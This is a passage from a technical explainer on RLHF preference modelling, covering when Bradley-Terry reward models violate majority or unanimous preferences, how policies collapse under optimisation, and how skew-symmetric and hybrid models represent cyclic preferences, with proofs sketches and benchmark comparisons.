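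Majority consistency can fail even with free scores. In the example of the five people and three colours, the majorities rank blue first, red second and green third, but the fitted scores give a different order. A reversal of a unanimous preference can happen only when the reward is restricted. With free scores and equally common pairs, the unanimously preferred response gets more Borda points from every person, so its fitted score is higher.

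*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the reversal to a limit on the size of the head's weights. When annotators disagree, large weights increase the loss, because every confident prediction adds a large loss for the people who chose the other response. Pairs that are common, or whose embeddings are far apart, have the most influence on how the head distributes its limited weight. A rare or tiny difference has little influence even if everyone agrees about it.

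Hollender and Kraiczy also show that more flexible rewards can still reverse unanimous preferences. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2 and suitable limits on their weights. For polynomials, they place enough responses that only one polynomial of the allowed degree produces the best scores, then add a near-copy of a response that this polynomial ranks contrary to everyone's preference. For degree 2, eight responses are enough. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size. These are worst cases built to defeat a particular class of rewards, and they don't show how often ordinary feedback would cause a reversal.

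### Changing the data or the rule

Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the comparisons instead of the reward. The annotators in their model could also be written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which prefers some direction in the embedding. They prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs outside the dataset, if two conditions hold. The difference vectors between compared responses must point in all directions equally often, and they must all have the same length. (At least two annotators must also differ.)

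With such data, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of $w$ and its angle to that annotator's direction. A head that reverses a unanimous preference can't be the best fit, because we could turn $w$ closer to every annotator's direction at once and reduce everyone's loss. In two dimensions, the fitted direction therefore always lies between those of the annotators.

The second condition can be loosened, because the guarantee still holds if the lengths vary in the same way for every direction and every annotator. If the lengths depend on the direction, the guarantee can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Hollender and Kraiczy give a case in which the fitted head reverses a unanimous preference. Dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss makes the lengths equal, but the gaps between the deployed scores then no longer predict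 the shares of people who prefer each response. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder in 4,096 dimensions, and would require re-weighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

Majority consistency can still fail with such data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of annotators share one direction and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, and to switch completely to the other direction if 2% of annotators change their minds. A compromise between the two directions may be better.

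Ge and colleagues first try a different rule, which penalises the model only for disagreeing with the majority on a pair, whatever the margin. This restores majority consistency but can still reverse a unanimous preference, as can every linear rule that uses only the majorities. When no linear head can match all the majorities, the rule must go against some of them, and its input doesn't distinguish unanimous majorities from narrow ones.

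A second rule passes both tests. It scores each response by the number of other responses it beats, called its Copeland score, and then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear head can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The computation is manageable, but it requires the majority preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and don't claim to outperform existing methods.

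Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that a linear head can satisfy both standards. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and compute the smallest total correction that satisfies both. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they discard enough of them to break it. A new response has no correction, so a developer can deploy only the linear part. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part's own errors. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than linear Bradley-Terry training.

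### One label per comparison

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain why standard training succeeds in practice if it violates such basic standards. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, the paper finds that RLHF does respect majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

The best-fit condition suggests why. If every pair of responses has exactly one label, a response's number of wins is the number of rivals it beats, which is its Copeland score according to those labels. All pairs are then equally common, so a model with free scores ranks responses by wins, and the Borda count and the Copeland rule give the same order. If the labels contain no cycle, that order agrees with every label.

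The guarantee is weaker than it appears because it applies to the labels, not to the preferences of the population. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a single label will favour B 40% of the time. But a reward model also learns from many similar comparisons across prompts. Where its embedding treats them alike, the model has to fit the average of their labels, which approximates the share of people who hold each preference.

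### From the score to the policy

When reinforcement learning penalises the policy for drifting from its starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In best-of-$n$ selection, the developer samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows the results of both methods for the cycle with ten times as many comparisons of A and B, starting from a model that gives each response a third of the time.

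| Use of the scores | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 1$ | 43% | 32% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.1$ | 95% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Best of 4 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Best of 16 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

With equal sampling, the three scores would have been equal and reinforcement learning would have left the policy unchanged. Because the sampling was unequal, the trained policy nearly always answers A.

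Liu and colleagues point out that a fully optimised policy tends to collapse to a single response as the penalty approaches zero, whether or not some response beats all the others. Even when one does, the policy may collapse to a different response. In the colour example, it collapses to red.

The policy can collapse even when the reward model fits the preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the correct score gap is 0.41, and a policy that started with even odds gives A 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Misfit affects which response the policy collapses to.

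If the developer collects new comparisons from the trained policy, the mix of pairs changes again. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the table gives mostly A, sometimes C and almost never B, so nearly all comparisons of different responses are between A and C. People prefer C to A, and a reward model fitted to the new data ranks C first, A second and B last. A policy trained on those scores, from the same starting model, gives almost only C. In the next round, B's few comparisons are nearly all with C, and two thirds of people prefer B to C. With enough data, the reward model would therefore rank B first, and the favourite would keep changing, from A to C to B and back to A. But the policy that favours C gives B only about three times in a million, so a dataset of ordinary size would probably contain no comparisons with B, and so no evidence that people prefer B to C.

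### When the misfit matters

In a perfectly symmetric cycle, replacing the one response a policy always gives with another wouldn't help. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so whichever response the policy gives, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative. An even mix of the three does better, because no single response beats it more than half the time. Equilibrium training looks for such mixes. A policy that collapses to one response loses this advantage, and the response's high score wrongly suggests that people agree on the winner.

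The harm is clearer when a better single response exists. If a policy always answers red, people never get blue, which a majority prefers to both alternatives. The linear head ranks the 50-word answer first, although 80% of people prefer another answer to it.

Many misfits do no such damage. The scores put a pair in the wrong order only if the error in log-odds is larger than the predicted score gap and in the opposite direction. When people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C at 90% each, the best fit predicts 84%, 84% and 96%. All three predictions are wrong, but the order is right, so best-of-$n$ selection picks the same response as it would using the true majority preferences. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from C somewhat faster than the true preference for A over C justifies. A cycle among poor responses matters even less, since the policy soon stops producing them.

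A misfit can be harmful even when the excess loss is low. In the example of two unequal groups, the best fit has an excess loss of only 0.003 nats per pair, because every pooled preference is close to even. C's score is 0.055 higher than A's. If the three responses start out equally likely, reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ only slightly favors C, producing it 34% of the time and A 32%. But best-of-$n$ selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the best of 16 is C 99.8% of the time, even though C has the lowest average utility and a third of annotators strongly prefer A.

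For important prompts, a developer can collect direct comparisons between the response the policy now favours and its closest rivals, including responses the policy has stopped producing. If two-thirds of people prefer a rival, about 38 labels are enough to put the result two standard errors from an even split, by the earlier calculation. These comparisons would show that people prefer C to A, or blue to red, but not how strongly the minority prefers A in the two-group example, because each label records only which response someone chose.

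## What comparison models of fixed rank can express

A reward model can't express a cycle because it reduces each response to one number before comparing responses. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues can express cycles because it gives each response a vector and compares two vectors directly, but the dimension of the vectors limits which sets of preferences it can express.

### The skew-symmetric product

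In the simplest version, each response has a vector of two numbers, $v = (a, b)$. The log-odds that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the log-odds matrix is skew-symmetric, and a response always ties with itself. The product also equals the length of $v_i$ times the length of $v_j$ times the sine of the counterclockwise angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. So $i$ beats $j$ whenever $j$ is less than half a turn counterclockwise from $i$.

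If the vectors for A, B and C lie at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle of radius 1, B is 120° counterclockwise from A, as C is from B and A is from C. The log-odds that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A are then each the sine of 120°, or 0.87, which gives each preference a probability of 70%. Shortening the vectors to length 0.89 lowers the log-odds to 0.69 and gives the earlier cycle, in which each preference has a probability of 2/3.

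Bradley-Terry is the case in which $b = 1$ for every response. The log-odds are then $a_i - a_j$, and $a$ is the score. All the vectors end on a horizontal line above the origin, so they fit within half a turn and can't form a cycle. The strength-and-consistency model of Bertrand and colleagues also fits this form, because it multiplies each Bradley-Terry vector by the player's consistency.

Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of coordinates, and the model adds up the products:

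$$\ell_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{m/2} \left(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the length of the vectors, which is always even. The log-odds matrix has rank at most $m$, and any skew-symmetric matrix of rank $m$ can be written this way. The vector length $m$ is separate from the embedding dimension $d$, so a network with $d = 4{,}096$ might compute a vector with $m = 2$ or $m = 4$ from its embedding. The network computes each response's vector independently of the competing response, so it needs one pass per response rather than one per pair.

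The idea came from predicting games. In 2016, Chen and Joachims proposed the blade-chest model, which gives each player a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence. The log-odds that A beats B are the dot product of A's blade with B's chest, minus the dot product of B's blade with A's chest. This is the formula above under other names. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes this model and adds a term for each player's overall strength, computed from the same vectors. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, from 2018, adds a skew-symmetric product to the ordinary difference in Elo ratings.

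### A cycle and a winner

Suppose A, B and C are flawed answers whose majorities form a cycle, and D is a correct answer that beats all three. Two dimensions can't represent this. Any three vectors in a plane satisfy

$$\ell_{BC}\, v_A + \ell_{CA}\, v_B + \ell_{AB}\, v_C = 0$$

In a cycle, all three coefficients are positive, so the vectors surround the origin and some positive combination of them cancels out. Taking the product of D's vector with both sides gives

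$$\ell_{BC}\,\ell_{DA} + \ell_{CA}\,\ell_{DB} + \ell_{AB}\,\ell_{DC} = 0$$

If D beat all three, every term would be positive and the sum couldn't be zero. The same argument rules out a response that loses to all three.

A two-dimensional model must therefore get at least one of the six majorities wrong. A single score per response can do equally well here, by ranking D first and getting one majority in the cycle wrong. The two-dimensional model is better only when there is a cycle and no other response beats all of its members or loses to all of them.

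### Which majorities fit in two dimensions

Rajkumar and colleagues prove that this obstruction is the only one in two dimensions. They show that a tournament can come from a log-odds matrix of rank 2 exactly when it is locally transitive, which means that for every response, the responses it beats contain no cycle and neither do the responses that beat it.

The proof uses an operation called a flip, which reverses every result between a chosen set of responses and the rest, and leaves all other results unchanged. In the ordering A, B, C, flipping B reverses its results against A and C, so B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, which is a cycle.

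A flip multiplies the vectors of the chosen responses by −1, which doesn't change how many dimensions they need. A flip class contains all the tournaments that flips can turn into one another, so either all of them fit in $m$ dimensions or none do. Bradley-Terry can represent every ordering, so every ordering fits in two dimensions, and so does every tournament in its flip class. If we pick any response in a locally transitive tournament and flip all the responses it beats, the result is always an ordering.

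We can use this to count the locally transitive tournaments. Starting from one ordering of $n$ responses, flips produce $2^{n-1}$ tournaments, and $n$ of these are orderings. There are $n!$ orderings in all, so the total is $2^{n-1}\,n!/n = 2^{n-1}(n-1)!$.

| Responses | All tournaments | Possible with one score each | Possible with two-dimensional vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 48 |
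| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 384 |
| 10 | 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | 185,794,560 |

With ten responses, two-dimensional vectors can represent about 51 times as many tournaments as scores can, but still only about one in 190,000 of all possible tournaments.

When a developer needs a ranking despite cycles, the best one is easier to find if the tournament is locally transitive. In general, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In a locally transitive tournament, however, the responses can be ordered around a circle, and the best ranking follows the circle once around from some starting point. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, finds the circular order, which leaves only $n$ starting points to check.

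They also examined 114 tournaments from a public library of preference data, including preferences about election candidates, sushi and cars. Each had between 5 and 23 items. Two thirds were locally transitive, including any with no cycles. For those of the rest with at most nine items, they computed an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed, and found that four or six were always enough. This is some evidence that real majorities need few dimensions, though none of the examples they list involves responses from a language model.

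### How the required dimension grows

A forbidden configuration is a tournament that doesn't fit in $m$ dimensions but would fit if we removed any one response. For $m = 2$, the only forbidden configurations are a three-way cycle plus a response that beats all three, and a three-way cycle plus a response that loses to all three. These two are flips of each other. For larger $m$ too, if a tournament is a forbidden configuration, so is every other tournament in its flip class, and each of these classes includes a tournament in which one response beats all the others.

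Rajkumar and colleagues prove that four dimensions cannot represent a particular tournament of 12 responses. One response beats the other 11, each of the 11 beats five of the other ten, and for any two of the 11, exactly two responses lose to both. They believe that four dimensions are also too few for a similar tournament of eight responses, but haven't been able to prove it.

They also prove that representing every tournament of $n$ responses requires a dimension at least of order $\sqrt{n}$. The proof adapts a theorem of Jürgen Forster on matrices of positive and negative signs. If the entries of such a matrix are spread evenly over many independent patterns, no low-rank matrix can have the same signs.

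The number of dimensions needed for a single tournament has an upper bound that depends on how far the tournament is from an ordering. To measure this distance, we rank the responses in some order and count those that beat at least one response ranked above them. The construction starts with two dimensions for the order, then corrects the upsets one response at a time. Each correction adds a matrix of rank 2, however many upsets the response has, and changes only the results between that response and the ones above it. If $\mu$ is the smallest count over all orders and flips, then $2(\mu + 1)$ dimensions are enough. In the example with a cycle and a winner, $\mu$ is 1, so four dimensions are enough.

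When upsets are common, a simpler bound is more useful than this one. An $n \times n$ matrix has rank at most $n$, so $n$ dimensions are always enough, or $n-1$ if $n$ is odd. Eight dimensions can therefore represent any preferences among nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked for one prompt.

A counting argument shows that some tournaments need a dimension proportional to $n$. It uses a theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 about the signs of polynomials. If $M$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ depend on $N$ variables, with $M \ge N$, they can produce at most $(4eDM/N)^N$ different patterns of positive and negative signs. In our case, the variables are the $nm$ coordinates of the vectors. The polynomials are the $n(n-1)/2$ log-odds, each of degree 2. The number of tournaments that fit in $m$ dimensions is therefore at most

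$$\left(\frac{4e(n-1)}{m}\right)^{nm}$$

There are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ tournaments in total. If all of them fit, then taking logarithms and writing $c$ for $m/(n-1)$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \le c \log_2 \frac{4e}{c}$$

This is false when $c$ is less than about 0.068. So some tournaments of 1,000 responses need at least 70 dimensions (rounded up because the rank must be even), whereas $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32. Below about 215 responses, $\sqrt{n}$ is larger than this lower bound.

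The count also shows that such tournaments are typical. With 60 dimensions, a model can represent fewer than one in $10^{14{,}000}$ of the tournaments of 1,000 responses. However, the count treats all tournaments as equally likely, and people's preferences are far more orderly than coin flips. It also doesn't identify any particular tournament that is hard to represent, but Forster's method can. Rajkumar and colleagues conjecture that tournaments like their 12-response example need more than $n/2$ dimensions.

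### Expressing any table

Zhang and colleagues describe their model as fully expressive because its vectors can be chosen to reproduce any given skew-symmetric log-odds matrix. This is compatible with the limits above because their first theorem uses vectors with $2n$ coordinates for $n$ responses, so the dimension grows with the number of responses.

In the construction, the first $n$ coordinates of a response's vector are all zero except for a 1 that marks which response it is. The other $n$ coordinates are half of the response's own row in the log-odds matrix. The product of two vectors then takes half of the log-odds from each response's row. This proves that suitable vectors exist, but they only store the matrix, so they can't be used to predict comparisons with a new response.

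A second theorem by Zhang and colleagues needs only $n$ coordinates when $n$ is even, because the matrix splits into $n/2$ independent rotations that each use one pair of coordinates. But by the counting argument, no model with a fixed $m$ can express every preference among an unlimited number of responses.

### Matching percentages takes more dimensions

So far we have mostly asked which response wins each pair. Reproducing the percentages can take many more dimensions, even without a cycle.

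Suppose ten responses have a clear order, and in every pair 90% of people prefer the higher-ranked one. A single score per response can predict the preferred response in all 45 pairs. But the log-odds matrix, with 2.2 everywhere above the diagonal and −2.2 everywhere below it, has rank 10, so matching every percentage exactly requires vectors with ten coordinates.

A good approximation takes far fewer. For each kind of model, the table shows what share of the sum of squared log-odds the best fit accounts for in this example, and how many free numbers the model has for ten responses. A general table of log-odds has 45.

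| Model | Free numbers | Share of squared log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 9 | 73% |
| $m = 2$ | 17 | 89% |
| $m = 4$ | 30 | 97% |
| $m = 6$ | 39 | 99.4% |
| $m = 8$ | 44 | 99.9% |
| $m = 10$ | 45 | 100% |

The best fit with $m = 2$ gets every winner right but some preference strengths wrong. It spaces the ten vectors 18° apart, so the first and last are 162° apart. Because the sine of 162° equals the sine of 18°, the model predicts that 70% of people prefer the best response to the worst, the same as for two neighbours in the ranking. It predicts 94% for responses five places apart. Bradley-Terry can't make this error because its predicted preference always grows with distance in the ranking.

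If mistaken clicks explain the 90% figure, a different link function fixes the problem without extra dimensions. A high rank in the log-odds can therefore come from the wrong link function rather than from complicated preferences.

### Limits that come from the embedding

Longer vectors don't remove the limits of a frozen embedding. Suppose a linear layer computes each response's vector from its embedding, and the embedding of the 200-word answer is again 0.8 times that of the 50-word answer plus 0.2 times that of the 800-word answer. The vectors then have the same relationship, so

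$$\ell_{50,200} = 0.2\,\ell_{50,800}, \qquad \ell_{200,800} = 0.8\,\ell_{50,800}$$

If the short answer beats the long one, the ranking is short, medium, long. If the long answer beats the short one, the ranking reverses. The medium answer always comes second, as it does with a linear head, and the three can't form a cycle whatever the value of $m$.

More generally, a response can't beat all the others if its embedding is a weighted average of theirs. Its log-odds against them, averaged with the same weights, equal its log-odds against itself, which are zero. Two responses with the same embedding still tie. Training the whole network can remove these restrictions, as it can for an ordinary reward model.

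### Adding a separate score

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a model with $m = 2$ can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, whatever the cycle's length, but that a model with $m = 4$ can represent at least one such arrangement. In a version of their construction, the first pair of coordinates places the cycle's members evenly around a circle and the winner at the origin. The second pair works like a Bradley-Terry score of 1 for the winner and 0 for the other responses. The winner then has log-odds of 1 against each of the others, and the cycle is unaffected.

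They also claim that, for any fixed $m$, there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single other item. Their proof assumes particular vectors for the members of the cycle, with each member at the same point on the circle in every pair of coordinates. The other item's log-odds against the members then follow a single sine wave. Since the wave averages zero around the circle, some member of a large enough cycle must beat or tie with that item.

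But one pair of coordinates can reproduce the same log-odds for this cycle if we make the vectors longer by a factor of $\sqrt{m/2}$. When $m$ is at least 4, this leaves a second pair of coordinates for the winner, so the proof rules out only one set of vectors.

A similar claim about whole tournaments follows from flip classes. For any $m$, some tournament doesn't fit in $m$ dimensions. If we take one with as few responses as possible and flip it so that one response beats all the others, the result still doesn't fit. Removing that response makes it fit, because every smaller tournament fits. So for every $m$, some tournament fits in $m$ dimensions but stops fitting when a response that beats all the others is added.

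Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a separate score to the product:

$$\ell_{ij} = r_i - r_j + \sum_{l=1}^{m/2} \left(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\right)$$

The model keeps the vectors at a fixed length, so their product can't exceed some maximum. If that maximum is 1, a response whose score is more than 1 above all the others beats every one of them, however complicated the preferences among the others are. The implementation also limits scores to a fixed range, which has to be wide enough to allow a gap of that size.

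The same model can represent the gourmets imagined by Jiang and colleagues, whose preferences form one cycle among everyday foods and another among luxuries. The embeddings for both cycles can lie on the same circle, and a large gap in score places the luxuries above the everyday foods. With $m = 2$ and a score, the model can rank any number of such groups one above another. The product alone with $m = 2$ can't represent a single cycle with a better response above it.

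Adding the score is equivalent to adding two coordinates, $r$ and a constant 1, so a model with $m = 2$ and a score has a log-odds matrix of rank up to 4. Huang and colleagues count this as 2 + 1 dimensions because the constant isn't learned. A product with $m = 4$ can express anything this model can. The separate score probably helps because training doesn't have to make one coordinate constant.

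The product in the formula is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, responses on one side of the circle do better on average than those on the other, and the product contributes to the ranking. In a model that Huang and colleagues trained on real preference data, with vectors of length 1, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The learned score therefore didn't include all of the transitive part of the preferences, and a developer who kept only the score would lose some of the ranking.

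### Estimating a table of low rank

Someone has to choose the rank of a fixed-rank model, and fitting the model's vectors is a non-convex problem, so an optimiser may stop at a solution that isn't the best. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, by Sze Ming Lee and Yunxiao Chen, avoids both difficulties by estimating the log-odds matrix directly.

The method limits the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. These are nonnegative numbers that measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to the matrix. A matrix of rank $m$ has only $m$ nonzero singular values, so a limit on their sum favours a few strong patterns but still allows many weak ones. The estimator picks the skew-symmetric matrix $A$ that makes the observed choices most likely, subject to

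$$\|A\|_* \le C n$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $C$ controls how complex the matrix can be. The problem is convex, so the algorithm can find the best matrix overall. A developer can choose $C$ by testing several values on held-out comparisons.

Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability, the average squared error in the estimated preference probabilities is at most a constant times

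$$C\sqrt{\frac{1}{p\,n}}$$

if the true matrix satisfies the limit and all pairs have a similar chance, $p$, of being compared. Since $pn$ is roughly the number of other items that each item meets, four times as many opponents halve the bound. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from the constant.

They tested the estimator on two sets of professional matches, training on past results and predicting held-out ones. The last row gives the value of $C$ that worked best on the validation data.

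| | StarCraft II | Men's tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs who had met | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy of Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of the low-rank estimator | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Chosen value of $C$ | 2.98 | 0.43 |

The estimator did clearly better than Bradley-Terry on StarCraft II, where players choose among units with different strengths and weaknesses. It did slightly worse on tennis, which suggests that its extra freedom does little harm when a single score per player is adequate. The StarCraft II result doesn't prove that the majorities contain cycles, because Bradley-Terry can put players in the wrong order even when a correct order exists. The estimator's limit on the norm also restrains estimates for players with few matches, which ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't do.

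The guarantee requires each item to be compared with at least on the order of $\log n$ others. Chatbot Arena's comparisons of whole language models could satisfy this condition, but typical reward-model data can't, because each response is compared with only one other. A model of individual responses also has to compute their vectors from the text, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

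## Reward models that allow cycles, and what they gain

Researchers have built three kinds of preference model that can represent cycles: networks that read both responses together, the general preference model, and a hybrid that adds a score to that model. On tests made of cycles, all three clearly beat models that give each response a single score. On ordinary benchmarks, their gains are mostly small, and it is hard to show that the ability to represent cycles contributes to them.

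### What each design reads and computes

The most direct design is a network that reads the prompt and both responses together and returns the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. Zhang and colleagues describe two versions. One joins the three texts with separators and trains a new last layer to predict the preference. The other prompts a language model to choose the better of two summaries and uses the model's output for a single token as the log-odds. In principle, such a network can represent any table of preferences, because it can score each pair separately.

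Swapping the two responses should only reverse the sign of the log-odds. But a language model reads from left to right, so the response in second place gets different treatment from the one in first place, and the prediction can depend on the order. Shuffling the order during training reduces this effect without removing it. If $f(A, B)$ is the network's output with A first, a developer can run both orders and use

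$$\ell_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(A,B) - f(B,A)\big)$$

which is always skew-symmetric but takes two passes per pair.

Comparing every pair of $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ passes, or 120 for 16 responses, and each pass is longer because it contains two responses. With a 100-token prompt and 500-token responses, scoring the 16 responses separately means processing 9,600 tokens, while comparing all the pairs means processing 132,000, or 264,000 if each pair is compared in both orders. A knockout tournament finds a winner in 15 comparisons, but if the preferences are cyclic, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired.

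The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues avoids this cost by reading each response separately and comparing short vectors afterwards. The trained version has two features that the bare skew-symmetric product lacks. It scales every response's vector to length 1, and a small extra layer, which reads only the prompt $x$, gives each pair of coordinates a weight $\lambda_l(x) \ge 0$:

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{l=1}^{m/2} \lambda_l(x)\left(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\right)$$

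The constant $\tau$ is 0.1, so with all weights equal to 1 the log-odds can range from −10 to 10. The weights should let the model emphasise, say, creativity for one prompt and following instructions for another. When $m = 2$ there is only one weight, which can make all the preferences for a prompt stronger or weaker but can't change which response is preferred.

With the vectors' length fixed, the model can no longer represent Bradley-Terry exactly, but it can come very close. If all the vectors lie within a 17° arc, the log-odds reach about 3 and stay within 2% of additive, because the sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle.

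The hybrid of Huang and colleagues computes its score and its vector in the same pass. The trained version clips each score to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Two scores can therefore differ by at most $2\delta$, which limits how far a score can raise a response above a cycle. If $\delta$ is 3 and the cyclic part can reach 1, a group of responses is sure to beat the next only if its scores are more than 1 higher, so at most six groups can be ranked this way. If a prompt's weights let the cyclic part exceed $2\delta$, no score difference can guarantee a win. Responses clipped at the same limit also get the same score, so only the cyclic part separates them. Huang and colleagues don't list $\delta$ among their hyperparameters. Removing the clipping changed their benchmark averages by at most about half a point, so the limit probably matters little on ordinary test items.

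| Design | Input to each pass | Output of each pass | Passes for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | prompt and one response | a score | 16 |
| Pair-reading network | prompt and two responses | log-odds | 120, or 240 in both orders |
| General preference model | prompt and one response | a vector of $m$ numbers | 16 |
| Hybrid | prompt and one response | a score and a vector | 16 |

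### Tests made of cycles

To test their model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built some from UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated ratings of each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when each pair is judged by a different criterion. For instance, A might be rated above B for honesty, B above C for truthfulness, and C above A for helpfulness. They made four datasets this way. Each dataset used three of the four criteria and had between 216 and 363 instances. They trained both models from Gemma-2B for 50 epochs.

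| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Any strict ordering of three responses in a cycle gets either one or two of the three pairs right. A single score can therefore reach at most 66.7% accuracy if every pair counts equally, and a random ordering averages 50%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results are close to the 66.7% maximum, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry behaves like a random guess on cyclic data. An accuracy of 62.4% means that the scores got two pairs right in about 87% of the cycles.

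Bradley-Terry training doesn't optimize for that ceiling. When the three pairs are equally common, its best fit gives all three responses the same score, and small leftover differences decide the order. The result of exactly 50.0% is what we would expect from such ties. The higher results suggest that something broke the ties in a way that improved accuracy, as happens when one pair in a cycle is rarer in the training data than the other two.

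The 100% results confirm that the general preference model can fit cycles in practice as well as in theory, but they don't show that it can recognise one. Every triple in these datasets is cyclic, so a model that has learned that A beats B and B beats C could always predict that C beats A. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs. The cycles exist only because the criterion changes from pair to pair and the model isn't told which one applies. If the input included the criterion, an ordinary reward model could learn a separate score for each criterion and get every pair right.

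Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats all three members of the cycle on the relevant criteria. Accuracy rose in two stages, first to about 75% as the models learned which response was best, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. A general preference model with $m = 2$ never learned the cycle, as expected from the limits of two dimensions. With $m = 4$ it could represent all these preferences, but the hybrid learned the best response faster and ended with higher accuracy. They compared only these two kinds of model. A single score could have reached 83% by correctly ranking the three pairs that include the best response and two of the three pairs in the cycle.

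### Ordinary benchmarks

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, in categories that cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs collected by Skywork. With Gemma-2B, the average was 74.85% for Bradley-Terry and 82.29% for the general preference model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 90.56% and 91.90%. The general preference model's figures are for the best of four embedding dimensions, $m = 6$ with Gemma and $m = 8$ with Llama. They also tried versions without the prompt-dependent weights or the fixed vector length. Of the 16 combinations for Llama, three did worse than Bradley-Terry.

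When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, most of the gain disappeared. With Gemma-2B, the general preference model scored 80.99% and Bradley-Terry 79.76%, a difference of 1.23 points instead of 7.44. The difference shrank mainly because the Bradley-Terry baseline scored almost five points higher than in the first study, while the general preference model with $m = 2$ did about equally well in both. One possible reason is the constant $\tau$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.1 for every model and Zhang and colleagues list only for the general preference model. Dividing the score gap by 0.1 makes the predictions respond ten times as strongly to a change in the scores, which can matter a great deal in a short training run.

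Huang and colleagues mainly used RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the correct answer out of four.

| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model, $m = 2$ | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General preference model, $m = 4$ | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, $m = 2$ and a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, $m = 4$ and a score | 57.12% | 70.67% |

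The general preference model matched Bradley-Terry or scored below it in three of the four settings. The hybrid beat the best of the other models by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama, which are small differences for a benchmark of this size. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties category, in which several answers are correct, but every reported score there is a multiple of 1/102, so the hybrid's lead with Llama, 74.51% against 73.53%, is a single item. Design details affected the scores about as much as the choice of model did. Removing the fixed vector length from the larger Llama hybrid raised its average to 71.25%, higher than any figure in the table.

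Neither benchmark's answer key contains a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model could get every item right by scoring each correct answer 1 and each incorrect answer 0. A model that can express cycles might still do better on these items if its training data contained cycles, because fitting those cycles with a single score per answer could distort the scores of other answers. But if the Skywork pairs are like most reward-model data, they contain no loops of comparisons and so no direct evidence of cycles. Extra parameters, prompt-dependent weights, the choice of $\tau$ and chance are all simpler explanations for the gains.

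A better-controlled experiment would retrain the $m = 2$ model with its vectors confined to half of the circle. This model would have the same parameters, weights and vector length, but it couldn't form a cycle. Any advantage it kept over Bradley-Terry would have to come from something other than cycles.

### Training a policy to an equilibrium

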